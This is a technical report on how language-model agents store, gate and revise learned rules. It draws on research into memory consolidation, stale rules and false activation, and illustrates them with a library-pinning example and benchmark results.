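# Keeping a Learned Rule Within Its Scope: Activation, Testing and Revocation in Language-Model Agents

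## What a learned rule is and how it goes wrong

A learned rule is an instruction of the form "when C holds, do A" that an AI agent has acquired from experience or from a user's correction and may follow in later tasks. Such rules help an agent avoid repeating mistakes, but they can also cause new ones, because a rule that was right where the agent learned it can be wrong in the next project, or in the same project a year later. Keeping a rule within its scope means applying it only in situations where it is right and withdrawing it once a change has made it wrong.

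### How agents learn between tasks

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what it writes. An agent is a language model equipped with tools and the code that joins them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and code "scaffolding", and lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools. Scaffolding lets the model work towards a goal over many steps with little human oversight. A coding agent, for instance, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and checks the output, repeating this until the tests pass or it gives up.

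In this plain form the agent learns nothing from one task to the next, because its weights do not change while it works and the text of each session is gone when the next one starts. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent skills, describes an agent that has debugged a null-pointer exception (a common programming fault) a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

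Developers have several ways to carry something over from one session to the next. The simplest is a file of notes. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes notes about build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. It loads the opening part of the notes file into every new session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. In other systems, the model reviews the record of a task afterwards and writes a short lesson for next time. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, sorts the experience that agents keep as text into whole trajectories (step-by-step records of a task), insights, patterns and solutions. A larger option is a skill file, a folder of instructions for one type of task, often with scripts that the agent can run. People write many of these folders by hand, but an agent can also write one from its own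 successes and errors.

Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It continues the model's training on examples taken from experience until the new behaviour appears without a reminder in the prompt.

A rule's store is where the rule is kept, and it determines what people can do with the rule later. A text store keeps the rule as words in a file or database. People can inspect, edit or delete the words, and a different model can use them.

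A module store leaves the model's trained weights unchanged and adds a separate component that alters the model's computation. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach and detach, are a familiar example. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) also describes latent memory, which stores experience as intermediate values of the model's computation and changes no parameters.

Fine-tuning puts the rule into the model's weights, so the agent doesn't have to look it up. However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that once an experience has spread through the weights, its scope is difficult to localize, and tracing, expiring or deleting it becomes much harder than in an external store.

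*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) finds at least six structurally different things called "skills", including programs, written lessons, adapters and stored records of past episodes. A learned rule can take any of these four forms. Even a record of a past success works as a rule when an agent imitates it, though the record doesn't state when the rule applies.

### Condition, scope and gate

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a function that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 if not. The policy π picks the actions, T determines when to stop, and R is the interface (a name, inputs and outputs) through which the agent calls the skill. A learned rule in the minimal sense is C plus an action. This idea predates language models by decades. Anderson's ACT-R, a theory of human cognition,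 represents know-how as production rules, which pair a condition with an action.

The letter C can refer to a rule's scope, its condition or its gate, and the rest of this report depends on keeping them separate. The *scope* is the set of situations in which following the rule is right, whether or not anyone knows what they are. The *condition* is someone's written guess at the scope. The *gate* is the mechanism that determines whether the stored rule may influence behaviour in a given situation. Jiang and colleagues note that it often computes a score between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold. A wrong condition can cause the same failure as a faulty gate, but the two need different repairs.

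Take an invented case. A coding agent is at work in a repository, the collection of files that makes up one software project. It upgrades a library, a piece of outside code on which the project relies, from version 2 to version 3, and the build breaks, because version 3 has dropped a function that the project's build script calls. The agent goes back to version 2, the build passes, and the agent makes a note: "Pin this library at version 2." (To pin a library is to tell the installer to use that version and no newer one.)

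The rule is right, but only for projects whose build calls the missing function, and only while the newest release lacks it. The note includes neither condition. A week later the agent opens an unrelated repository that uses the same library, finds the note, and pins version 2 there too, although its code needs a feature that only version 3 has. Later the library's maintainers release version 3.1, which restores the function, but the agent keeps pinning version 2 in the first repository.

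Leaving the new release aside for a moment, a rule and a situation can meet in four ways:

| | The rule influences behaviour | The rule leaves behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation inside the scope** | Right activation: the agent pins version 2 in the first repository, and the build passes | Missed activation: the agent upgrades to version 3 in the first repository and breaks the build again |
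| **Situation outside the scope** | False activation: the agent pins version 2 in the unrelated repository | Right silence: the agent chooses a version there as if it had never made the note |

The false activation came partly from how the note was written. Rewriting experience into a short lesson tends to strip its conditions, and nothing in this note's wording gave the gate a reason to exclude it. The gate could also have used the note's location. In Claude Code, the notes that the agent writes for itself belong to one repository, while rules in the user's personal folder apply to every project on the machine. The sentence about the pin would do no harm elsewhere if it were stored among the repository's notes, but it would reach the second repository from the personal folder. A folder only roughly matches a rule's scope, though. If a third project had the same build script, the per-repository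 note would not reach it, and the agent would have to break that build to relearn the lesson.

So a tighter gate reduces false activations but increases missed ones, and which error is worse depends on the rule. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lean towards keeping rules active, because losing a critical rule, such as one for working through a list that runs over several pages, can make a task fail, whereas one mildly harmful rule among many has a diluted effect. That is sensible for rules about general procedure. For the pin, however, a false activation looks worse than a missed one. If the agent misses the pin where it applies, the build fails and the agent sees the failure within minutes. If the agent applies it where it does not belong, version 2 may well install without an error, with the problem appearing later or in somebody else's work.

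### Rules that were right and have gone stale

By the table's definitions, pinning in the first repository after version 3.1 is also a false activation, because the situation is now outside the rule's scope. It deserves a separate name, *staleness*, because the cause is different. The rule's scope shrank, and the agent did not apply the rule anywhere new. No test on the day the agent wrote the note could have found the fault, because it did not exist yet.

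Li notes that tools, base models and safety constraints drift, so a skill can remain valid in form but become wrong in operation. Rules about how to act are especially vulnerable to this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* observes that a workflow may hold only for one version of a tool or one interface. A rule's author can write some of these dependencies into its condition ("while the newest release lacks the function") so that the agent can check them, but this works only for changes the author foresaw.

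Stale rules are hard to catch because they often fail without an error. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field named "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field to "guests", but the agent writes "attendees" again at the next request. The service accepts the call, ignores the unrecognized field and stores a meeting without participants, and the agent tells the user that the event is scheduled.

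The stale pin is even harder to notice. Version 2 keeps installing and the build keeps passing, so every run looks like more support for the rule. Meanwhile, the project misses out on later changes, such as security fixes. To drop the pin, the agent needs *counterevidence*, an observation that the rule failed or that a condition it depends on no longer holds. Here that would be the release notes for version 3.1, which nobody has asked the agent to read.

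Recognising counterevidence can also take some inference. *STALE* (2026), which concerns memories that are no longer valid, describes a case where an older memory places a user in a coastal area with frost. In a later message, the user mentions sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering of agave plants. The user never mentions moving, but the old memory is probably out of date.

### Why relevance is not applicability

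Many text stores select rules by their similarity to the current task. They usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieve the rules whose embeddings are closest to the task's. This measures *relevance* (whether the rule is about the same things as the task), not *applicability* (whether following the rule is right in that situation).

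The note about the pin is highly relevant to the second repository, since it names the same library and bears on the same decision. But it is wrong there because of a fact about the build script. Neither the note nor the user's request mentions that fact, so comparing the two texts cannot reveal the error. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem, writing that helpful and harmful skills "look identical in embedding space". They add that the same skill can help on some types of task and hurt on others. A store therefore cannot solve the problem by sorting its rules into good and bad.

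A *near-miss case* is a situation that looks like those a rule covers but lies outside its scope. Such cases are common in ordinary programming. Xu and colleagues point out that Python's weekday function numbers Monday as 0, while the corresponding JavaScript function numbers Sunday as 0. If an agent learns in a Python project that day 0 is Monday, the rule will closely match a JavaScript scheduling task and shift every appointment by a day. *SkillCoach* (2026) makes the same point about large skill libraries, where the most dangerous candidates are near neighbours, such as two versions of a compliance checker or two scripts whose trigger conditions differ by one small business constraint. Near-miss cases are therefore the natural test of a gate.

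An agent may be able to carry out a rule that doesn't apply to its current task. *DeltaReplay* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone screens, separates the executability of a remembered step (roughly, whether some action available now would reproduce it) from its applicability (whether the operation advances the current task on the current screen). The agent should ignore a remembered step that is inapplicable. The pin is executable in any repository that uses the library, which is part of the danger, because no error message stops the agent from using it where it doesn't apply.

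Some memories are only partly applicable to a task. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user generally prefers a model named Atlas because it is familiar and quick to configure. The agent must choose a model for summarizing financial reports, and another model, Boreal, has better figures for this task. The user's preference is relevant and might reasonably settle a tie, but it should not outweigh the figures. An agent that recommends Atlas anyway gives an accurate memory too much weight.

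A memory can also be essential to a request without resembling it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) concerns cases where connecting the two takes world knowledge that the retrieval system lacks. If the user of the first repository asks the agent to "get everything ready for Friday's release", the request doesn't resemble a note about a library version, so the agent may update all the dependencies and break the build. This is a missed activation, and requiring closer resemblance would cause more of them.

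### What silence has to mean

A rule is silent in a situation when the agent behaves as it would have if the rule were absent from the store and everything else were the same. It is not enough that the agent did not invoke or mention the rule, because the rule may still have affected its behaviour. Language models' output is usually partly random, so two runs can differ even when the rule has no effect. "The same behaviour" therefore means the same probability for each course of action.

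This definition is stricter than a count of failed tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, use the term "memory-induced negative transfer" for cases where an agent succeeds at a task without the retrieved memories but fails with them in its prompt. This is the most visible form of false activation. If an agent wastes ten steps looking up old library versions and then finishes the task correctly, negative transfer has not occurred, but the rule still activated outside its scope.

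Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see influence where there was none. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) separates the delivery of a memory from its use and from the consequences of that use. An action that agrees with a delivered memory does not prove that the agent used it, since the agent may have had the same information from elsewhere or already planned the step. If the first repository's own documentation specifies version 2, the agent may pin the library to that version even without the note. The rule then has no effect within its scope, but this does no harm.

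It is especially hard to guarantee that a rule in the prompt has no effect where it doesn't apply, because the model computes each next word from all the text in front of it, including instructions meant for other occasions. It may give those instructions almost no weight, but nothing forces that weight to zero. Skill files reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent loads the body of a skill only when it judges the skill relevant, but the name and description of every installed skill are in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the text) from the start.

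Researchers disagree about how these leftovers cause harm. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) attributes it to the noise of a longer listing, even where the agent almost never invokes the extra skills. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) blames meaning more than length, because descriptions of irrelevant skills look like plausible alternative actions. Wang and colleagues trace one case in which a rule about checking playback on Spotify distracts an agent from the size limit in a request to buy a coffee grinder on Amazon, even though the task involves no music. The surest way to prevent such effects is a gate that keeps the rule out of the computation altogether, by leaving its text out of the prompt or by switching off the module that holds it.

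The steps for keeping a rule within its scope have a natural order. The first is to write down the rule with its conditions. The next is to choose what activates it, which depends on whether the rule is stored as text, in a module beside a frozen model, or in weights. Before the rule is allowed to act, someone has to test that it stays inactive outside its scope, and then admit, narrow or reject it based on the results. Later evidence may be a reason to suspend the rule, restore it if the alarm was false, or revoke it along with anything the agent has built on it.

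## Writing the rule so that it keeps its conditions

The agent misapplied the pin in the second repository because it never wrote down when the pin applies. Agents also lose conditions they did write down. Many memory systems have the model regularly rewrite its stored notes, merging related ones into fewer, more general lessons. This is called *consolidation*, and the model can drop a condition each time it does this.

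*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows one memory store through 200 rewrites for an agent doing chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. Early on, one entry had an instruction for tasks about looking at an object in the light: take the object to the desk lamp and switch the lamp on. By the last rewrite, 21 of the 38 entries had lamp instructions without that condition: always light objects with the desk lamp while planning and fetching. Only 8 of the 48 test tasks call for a lamp. The smallest model that used the store solved 35 of the 48 tasks after 20 rewrites but only 15 after 200, the same number as with no memory.

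### What repeated rewriting does to a store

A small model, GPT-5-nano, did the rewriting in that case, but stronger models have the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the transformation that turns one into the other. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, had it write lessons from correct solutions to them, and tested it on the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt.

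When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved at least 18 of the 19. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved 10, or 52.6%. (The abstract puts the failure rate at 54% and the introduction at 46%. Ten out of 19 means a failure rate of 47%, so the abstract seems to have swapped the share solved for the share failed.)

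After ten rounds of such updates, one store held a single entry: treat the largest object as a frame, delete it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is left. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. The model followed the entry and got all ten test grids wrong, whereas it got all ten right without memory.

Repeating the 19-puzzle experiment ten times gave a smaller contrast, with 70.0% solved after one-pass writing and 55.8% after streamed updates. Those runs compare the two schedules with each other and not with an agent that has no memory. A larger set of 33 puzzles supplies that baseline:

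| GPT-5.4, ten runs on 33 puzzles | Average share solved per run | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after 1 round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after 10 rounds of updates | 38.5% | 20 |

The first row shows 33 because the researchers chose only puzzles that the model had solved in at least half of its runs without memory. In the second row, the average is almost the same, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles. Bad luck can't explain that, since a model with even odds of solving a puzzle has less than one chance in a thousand of failing ten times in a row. To keep the average that high, the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles in about 83% of runs. So the lessons made some puzzles easier and stopped the model from solving others, as one would expect from rules that are right for one type of puzzle but active in all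 of them.

The solver's prompt included every lesson, with no gate to filter them. A good gate might therefore recover part of the loss, but it would need the conditions that rewriting removes.

Perhaps a capable agent would do better if it could manage its memory as it liked. Zhang and colleagues tried this with OpenCode, a coding agent that was free to inspect, revise and delete its own notes. They ran it with four models and tested each on 50 puzzles:

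| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. Comparing the best checkpoint with the last one exaggerates any decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5 dropped by six puzzles and Claude Sonnet 5 by five, which is weak evidence on its own. The other two each dropped by 11. Seven published memory systems also declined from their peak in at least one setting. Prompt length does not explain the declines, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (word fragments) lowered scores by less than four points.

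### Where the conditions go

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three causes, starting with misgrouping. Their puzzles came from six families, which the model had to discover. It took 71 steps and 568 examples for the model to hold examples of all six when it was free to keep raw solutions. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged solutions from different families into one lesson. No condition can be right for a merged lesson of this kind. For example, if one build fails because of a missing function and another because the disk is full, "upgrading this library breaks builds" describes neither failure.

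A condition can be lost even when lessons are grouped correctly, because each merger makes the wording more general. One lesson came from a puzzle about recolouring the largest object. After the first rewrite, it still gave maximum size as an example of what to compute. After 50 rewrites, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming one.

A task-switching experiment measured this loss on a larger scale. The agent worked through 15 types of task in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. One version wrote lessons from the current type only, while the other consolidated everything so far into a joint store. The version with the joint store finished 203 points behind. As judged by a language model, the joint store collected overgeneralized entries at about five times the rate of the separate stores, and useless entries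 at about twenty times the rate. Part of the separate stores' advantage came from the agent knowing when the task type had changed, which it may not be told in real use. But many agents already have a similar boundary, such as the edge of a repository.

The remaining cause, overfitting, has the opposite effect. When the researchers gave the model puzzles from a single family, its lessons included accidental features of those puzzles as conditions, so they kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

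Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of updating lessons after every puzzle, which helps show how much of the harm comes from the update step itself. Ordinary consolidation scored 43.2% on new puzzles from the same families. Letting the model add lessons but not reword old ones raised the score to 50.0%, and letting it delete lessons as well raised it to 64.0%. Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones gave 70.0%, and keeping the raw solutions instead gave 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues call rewording the most damaging component, but their numbers support this only weakly. Banning rewording alone gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation across runs, and hiding the old lessons scored 20 points higher than that ban.

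The benefit of hiding old lessons disappeared when the model updated after every eight puzzles. Larger batches helped on their own, and ordinary consolidation reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update. An agent that must consolidate should therefore do so rarely, use many episodes each time, and delete stale lessons instead of rewording them.

### Forms that hold a condition

A fixed format makes a lost condition visible, because it leaves an empty field. One format states a claim about the world in place of an instruction. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, write such claims as C ∧ A ⇒ Y: when condition C holds, action A produces the observable result Y. Suppose that the function missing from version 3 is called `bundle`. The pin then becomes:

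> If the build script calls `bundle` and the newest release lacks it (C), then upgrading to the newest release (A) makes the build stop with an error about `bundle` (Y).

When C is true, the agent now concludes that it should stay on version 2. C is false in the unrelated repository and becomes false once version 3.1 restores the function, so the claim makes no prediction in either case. The agent can also test the claim from its wording, by establishing C, doing A and looking for Y.

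Another format keeps the instruction and surrounds it with what a tester needs. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, use four fields, which for the pin might read:

- **Precondition:** the build script calls `bundle`, and the newest release lacks it.
- **Behaviour change:** install version 2 instead of the newest release.
- **Expected effect:** the build finishes without an error about `bundle`.
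- **Verifier:** run the build and its tests, and record whether they pass.

Writing out the fields exposes a weakness in this expected effect, which would keep confirming the pin even after the pin was outdated. A better entry would be that the build passes with version 2 and fails with the newest release.

An agent also needs to know where a rule came from and whether it is still in force. *EvoBelief* keeps an evidence record with each claim, and Tang and colleagues keep each admitted rule's test results and a record of later violations. *HabitusMem* (2026), which deals with memories about users, uses a compact format with fields for claim, evidence, scope and status. For the pin, the evidence would be the log of the failed build, the scope would be the first repository, and the status would be "active". A separate status is useful because a rule can be revoked without becoming false. If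 the user asks the agent to stop pinning versions, the claim about `bundle` is as true as before.

A scope field doesn't settle how general each noun in the rule should be. The pin might apply only to this project, or to any project whose build calls `bundle`. *EvoBelief* allows a claim to contain abstract roles, such as "the project", that stand for different objects on different occasions. A role widens only after evidence from varied objects. After one broken build, the claim covers only the first repository. If a second project that calls `bundle` breaks in the same way, "this repository" can become "any project whose build calls `bundle`". The library's name stays fixed because it was the same in both cases.

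A rule's condition field needs to describe something the agent can check. In one set of lessons for WebShop, a simulated online shop, an entry told the agent to keep turning pages of search results "until a suitable item appears" but didn't define "suitable". With that entry included, GPT-5.4-mini bought exactly the right product in 7 of 50 sessions. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only that entry, the number rose to 14. A second model went from 18 to 23, though each figure comes from a single run.

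An agent can also ignore a clear condition. Another ARC-AGI store held a lesson whose "when to use" field limited it to puzzles that keep the objects with the most common shape. GPT-5.4 applied it to a puzzle that keeps the largest object, and its score fell from ten out of ten grids to two. A written condition still needs a gate that checks it before the agent applies the lesson.

### Parameters instead of constants

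When a condition is awkward to write because it concerns a value that keeps changing, it may be easier to leave the value out of the rule and have the agent look it up each time. The pin would become "Install the newest release that provides every function the build calls." In the first repository, this gives version 2 now and version 3.1 later, and in the unrelated one it gives the newest release from the start. However, the agent must do a lookup before every installation, and the lookup can select the wrong release, for instance if a release keeps a function's name but changes what it does.

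*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports that an agent made this repair by itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules players must discover by playing. Each game has several levels, and what worked on one may fail on the next. The agent kept its knowledge in scripts and notes.

In the game m0r0, the player has to bring two markers together, and the horizontal control is mirrored. The direction that works on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and reversed again on level 6. In each of three runs, an agent using Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its script to make the direction a parameter, a value it had to supply each time it ran the script. On level 6 it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent corrected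 the stored value but left it as a constant. That value was wrong on level 6, so the agent failed again and changed it back.

This evidence comes from one game and three runs, and the constant only wasted some actions in the third run, which went on to clear every level of all 25 games. The case is still instructive because the bad repair looked good when the agent made it. Editing the constant fixed the immediate error but recreated the conditions for another.

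The agent's notes were worse than its scripts in this respect. In all three runs, the agent recorded the direction as a fact for each level and never included a reminder to test it again. It could have written "test the direction at the start of each level", but a model can overlook a written instruction, whereas a script won't run if a required parameter is missing.

Later rewriting can also make a well-written rule worse. In another game, an agent running on a smaller Qwen model wrote a movement script for level 2 that took the step size as a parameter. For level 3 it replaced this with a table of fixed steps.

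### Repairing the action and keeping the plan

A memory can also fail because its action is out of date, even though its plan still fits the task. Li and colleagues call such failures "memory-induced negative transfer" and studied an extreme case in ALFWorld. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, solved 72.4% of 134 tasks without retrieved memories, but only 20.1% with full records of past successes in its prompt.

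The plans in those records were sound, but the agent had made them under an older specification of the simulator's commands, and the model copied commands that no longer worked. When the researchers translated the outdated commands, changing just 19 of 877 lines, the success rate rose to 82.1%.

The method, MATE, does this after retrieval and before the agent acts. It removes old instructions from each record and splits the rest into steps, each with a precondition, an action and an effect. It then uses a fixed conversion table to replace outdated commands, but only where the match is exact, and trims the result to a token budget. MATE reached 81.3% with about a tenth of the text, and 51.5% without the conversion table.

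In MATE, a "precondition" is only whatever the simulator printed before the action, and nobody had worked out which part of it mattered. A bare list of the corrected actions, with no preconditions or effects, reached 79.1%, and the difference from MATE was not statistically significant. This shows that copying an action's surroundings into a field labelled "precondition" adds little, but it is weak evidence about whether conditions that state a rule's scope help.

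The repair also has limits. Somebody who knows both versions of the interface must supply the conversion table, and MATE leaves any command not in the table unchanged. Records made under the current specification needed no repair, and full records did about as well as MATE (79.9% against 76.9%). Full records did better on a trip-planning benchmark, where each decision constrains later ones. With the larger Qwen model, 11.3% of plans passed using full records, against 6.4% using MATE.

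For the pin, the equivalent would be a new installer release that changes the syntax for version constraints. The old command would fail, but the reason for staying on version 2 would still hold. An agent that treated this failure as evidence against the rule would discard a valid condition when only the command needed updating.

### How general a rule should be

Everything so far favours spelling conditions out. There is a respectable case for the opposite, which is that short, general rules carry over to situations nobody has seen yet. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, build a system on this idea for agents that call software tools. A language model compares a failed attempt with the correct one and writes an if-then rule to prevent the error. Its instructions forbid any words specific to the query or the tool. The system then translates each rule into five fields with fixed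 vocabularies (domain, qualifier, action, strength and tool category) and looks for the set of rules H that minimizes a description length:

MDL(H) = α · Σ ℓ(r) − [k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)], with p = k/n

Here ℓ(r) is the length of rule r in symbols, α sets how heavily length counts, n is the number of recorded failures, and k is how many of them the rules correct. The first part grows with every symbol in the rules. The second part is largest when the rules correct exactly half of the failures and smallest when they correct all or none. Correcting more failures lowers the second part only above the halfway point, so the search has to begin with rules that already correct most failures. Starting from the full set, the system deletes a rule, or widens it from one tool to a category of tools, whenever this lowers the total.

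The method improved accuracy on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that take several tool calls. A small Llama model answered 26.5% correctly without rules, 27.6% with the initial 72 rules, and 31.1% after the search had cut them to 67. On questions whose tools never appeared in training, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 43.1%. Asking a language model to merge the rules instead gave 27.5% on the ordinary questions, no better than leaving them unmerged. On a second benchmark, merging by prompt lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 52.1%. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on free rewriting.

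But the objective doesn't penalize a rule for breaking a task that the agent used to get right, because n counts only failures. Each symbol that narrows a rule's condition adds a penalty, and preventing a false activation does nothing to offset it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that rules could overgeneralize outside their intended scope, and they rely on people being able to read and remove them. The formula could address this by including already solved tasks in the data and penalizing each one that the rules break.

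Two of their sample rules omit a condition they depend on. One has the agent trace a maternal grandfather through the mother, one link at a time. The other has it resolve relations such as a paternal grandfather directly with a genealogy tool, without looking up unneeded relatives. The right method depends on whether the tool supports the relation in question, a condition that a third sample rule includes.

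RIMRULE's rules are mostly about procedure, such as breaking a question into steps, and procedures generalize well. The pin is a fact about one library. Without the specific words, it would become something like "if an upgrade breaks the build, return to the previous major version". This is decent advice for a first response, but it would keep projects on the old version even when they could have fixed the break with a one-line change.

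A rule can also be too detailed. One ALFWorld entry applied only to a mug that the agent had cooled in the fridge and was about to put in a cabinet that was already open. Such a rule almost never fires. It does no direct harm, but it takes up space, and the agent has to relearn the lesson for a cup. Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both in look-alike situations and on tasks the agent had already solved, which is a reason to start with a narrow rule and widen it later.

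A narrow rule produces no evidence about situations where it doesn't apply. If a third project calls `bundle` and its build breaks, the agent can widen the rule only if it notices that this failure resembles the old one. Explaining the original failure can let the agent widen the rule without waiting for varied cases. A programmer who understands why the build broke doesn't need a second broken build to know that any project calling `bundle` will have the same problem. RIMRULE generalizes this way, by explaining a failure and removing the details that the explanation doesn't use. But the resulting rule is only as good as the explanation, and a single failure usually has several possible explanations. Widening a rule based on an explanation seems reasonable when the agent can check the cause directly, as it can by searching the build script for `bundle`. Otherwise, waiting for varied cases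 is safer.

### Keeping the episode beside the rule

A rule in any form may omit a condition that later turns out to matter, and that condition can then be found only in the raw record of the episode. Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping such records as evidence, and their results give some support. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 91% of tasks with summarized logs of past attempts in its prompt, compared with 75% for the best of three systems that distil lessons from past attempts. When an agent working on the puzzles could choose between storing raw solutions and writing lessons, it mostly stored solutions, and turning off lesson-writing did not hurt its performance. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps, one lesson-writing system beat every version of the logs when the model was Claude Haiku 4.5.

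Episodes work poorly as rules, though, because they pile up without limit, and the 20.1% that Li and colleagues measured came from putting old records straight into the prompt. The two findings are compatible if the records stay in storage as evidence while the agent acts on a shorter rule that links back to them. The game-playing agent worked roughly this way. Its software kept a log of every action, up to 25 megabytes long, which the agent searched with scripts and never loaded whole. In one game, the agent's notes held a correct account of the player's size, then a mistaken correction, then a return to the first account, with neither version marked as withdrawn. The agent could still work with these contradictory notes because it could check the log.

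The link has to connect the evidence to the exact wording it supported. In ExpeL, a system that scores its lessons by votes, one entry began as specific advice about examining one object with another and had 28 votes. After 200 rounds of editing, it had 99 votes and advised the agent to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to any task. Most of those votes were for earlier versions with different content.

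For the pin, the episode is the log of the failed build, a few kilobytes of text with an error message that includes `bundle`. An agent that has kept the log can use it to recover the precondition missing from the note "Pin this library at version 2". Without the log, it would have to install version 3 and break the build again to find out why the note is there.

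## Deciding when a stored text rule reaches the agent

Suppose the agent now stores the pin with its full condition, that the build script calls `bundle` and the newest release lacks it. The agent still needs a gate to compare that condition with the current situation. For a rule stored as text, the gate decides whether the rule enters the prompt.

Gates differ mainly in the information they use. A gate can look up an exact key, compare the meanings of two texts, inspect the current state of the task, or wait until the agent has failed without the rule. A gate that doesn't read the build script can't detect whether the script calls `bundle`, however well it compares texts.

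### Exact keys and fixed triggers

The simplest gate is a lookup table. *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) uses one for tasks that arrive with condition codes, such as R-482 and SH-701 for a disrupted shipment. A program combines the codes into a key and searches the learned rules for it. If it finds the key, it can apply the stored answer without asking the model to interpret anything.

The tests deliberately make partial matches misleading. Each task has five conditions, which together form its key. A hash function (a calculation that scrambles its input) determines the right answer from the whole key, so no single code in it indicates the answer. For example, three keys might share the code R-482, where the right answer is the port of Ningbo for two of them and Hamburg for the third. An agent that learns "R-482 means Ningbo" will be wrong about the third. Shahmansoori calls this the "majority-vote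 trap".

The comparison systems were ExpeL and Full Reflexion, which stores written reflections on past failures. Shahmansoori gave both a search that filters by condition, and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini. After three training encounters with each type of error, they chose correctly on the first attempt this often:

| | Software integration | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Exact keys | 100% | 92.5% |
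| ExpeL | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Full Reflexion | 38.3% | 60.0% |

The gate explains only part of this gap. The right answers in the integration tasks had names like `salesforce-backup`, and the model sometimes chose the familiar `salesforce` even with the correct lesson in its prompt. The lookup avoided that error because a program, rather than the model, applied the answer.

Shahmansoori also calculates that if a model reads each of N conditions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets some right and some wrong is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.75 and N = 10, this is 94.4%, whereas an exact lookup never matches partially. The calculation assumes p rather than measuring it. Shahmansoori acknowledges that approximate methods may do better where conditions and answers are related in meaning, as they often are in ordinary software work.

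Exact matching can fail to activate a rule when it should. The 100% figure comes from a test in which every key had appeared in training. When the test also included unfamiliar keys, the figure fell to 80% for integration tasks, though shipping tasks showed no such drop.

A key can also contain fields that don't matter to the rule. If a key has N yes-or-no fields and only m of them matter, one stored key covers one of the 2^(N−m) combinations within the rule's scope. Two facts matter for the pin, so a key that also recorded whether the project runs on Windows, uses containers and has a test suite would cover one combination in eight. The agent would have to break more builds to learn the other combinations.

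For unfamiliar keys, PRECEPT can fall back on similarity or combine rules learned for single conditions. When it combines rules, it follows the one whose condition ranks highest (safety above compliance, compliance above preferences). After training on single conditions, the system chose correctly on the first attempt for all pairs of shipping conditions and 78% of triples, but for only 41.7% of pairs and 49.0% of triples in the integration tasks. A ranking like this could let a security policy that demands the newest release override the pin. But the ranking can be no better than the order the developers chose. The developers also supply the condition codes, so they would have to define "calls `bundle`" as a field before the agent could use it.

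Nor does an exact match protect against staleness. When Shahmansoori changed the correct answers after training, the old keys still matched, and first-attempt success on shipping tasks was 28.3%, against 40.0% for Full Reflexion. (PRECEPT deletes a rule after repeated failures, so it recovers later.)

A fixed trigger is looser than a key because it responds to one event regardless of the rest of the situation. *RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers in a system that writes skills while reinforcement learning trains the agent. A "general" trigger loads a skill at every step, and a "beginning" trigger loads it only at the first. An "action-pattern" trigger loads it when the agent's previous action matches a text pattern, so advice about reading search results can appear right after a search. Each loaded skill also has a short "when to use" line, and the model makes the final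 decision about whether to apply the skill.

For the pin, a trigger on the install command would fire too late, after the agent had installed version 3. A better trigger would fire when the agent opens the project's list of dependencies. But the agent opens a dependency list in both repositories, so the trigger would fire in both, and the model would still have to determine whether the pin applies.

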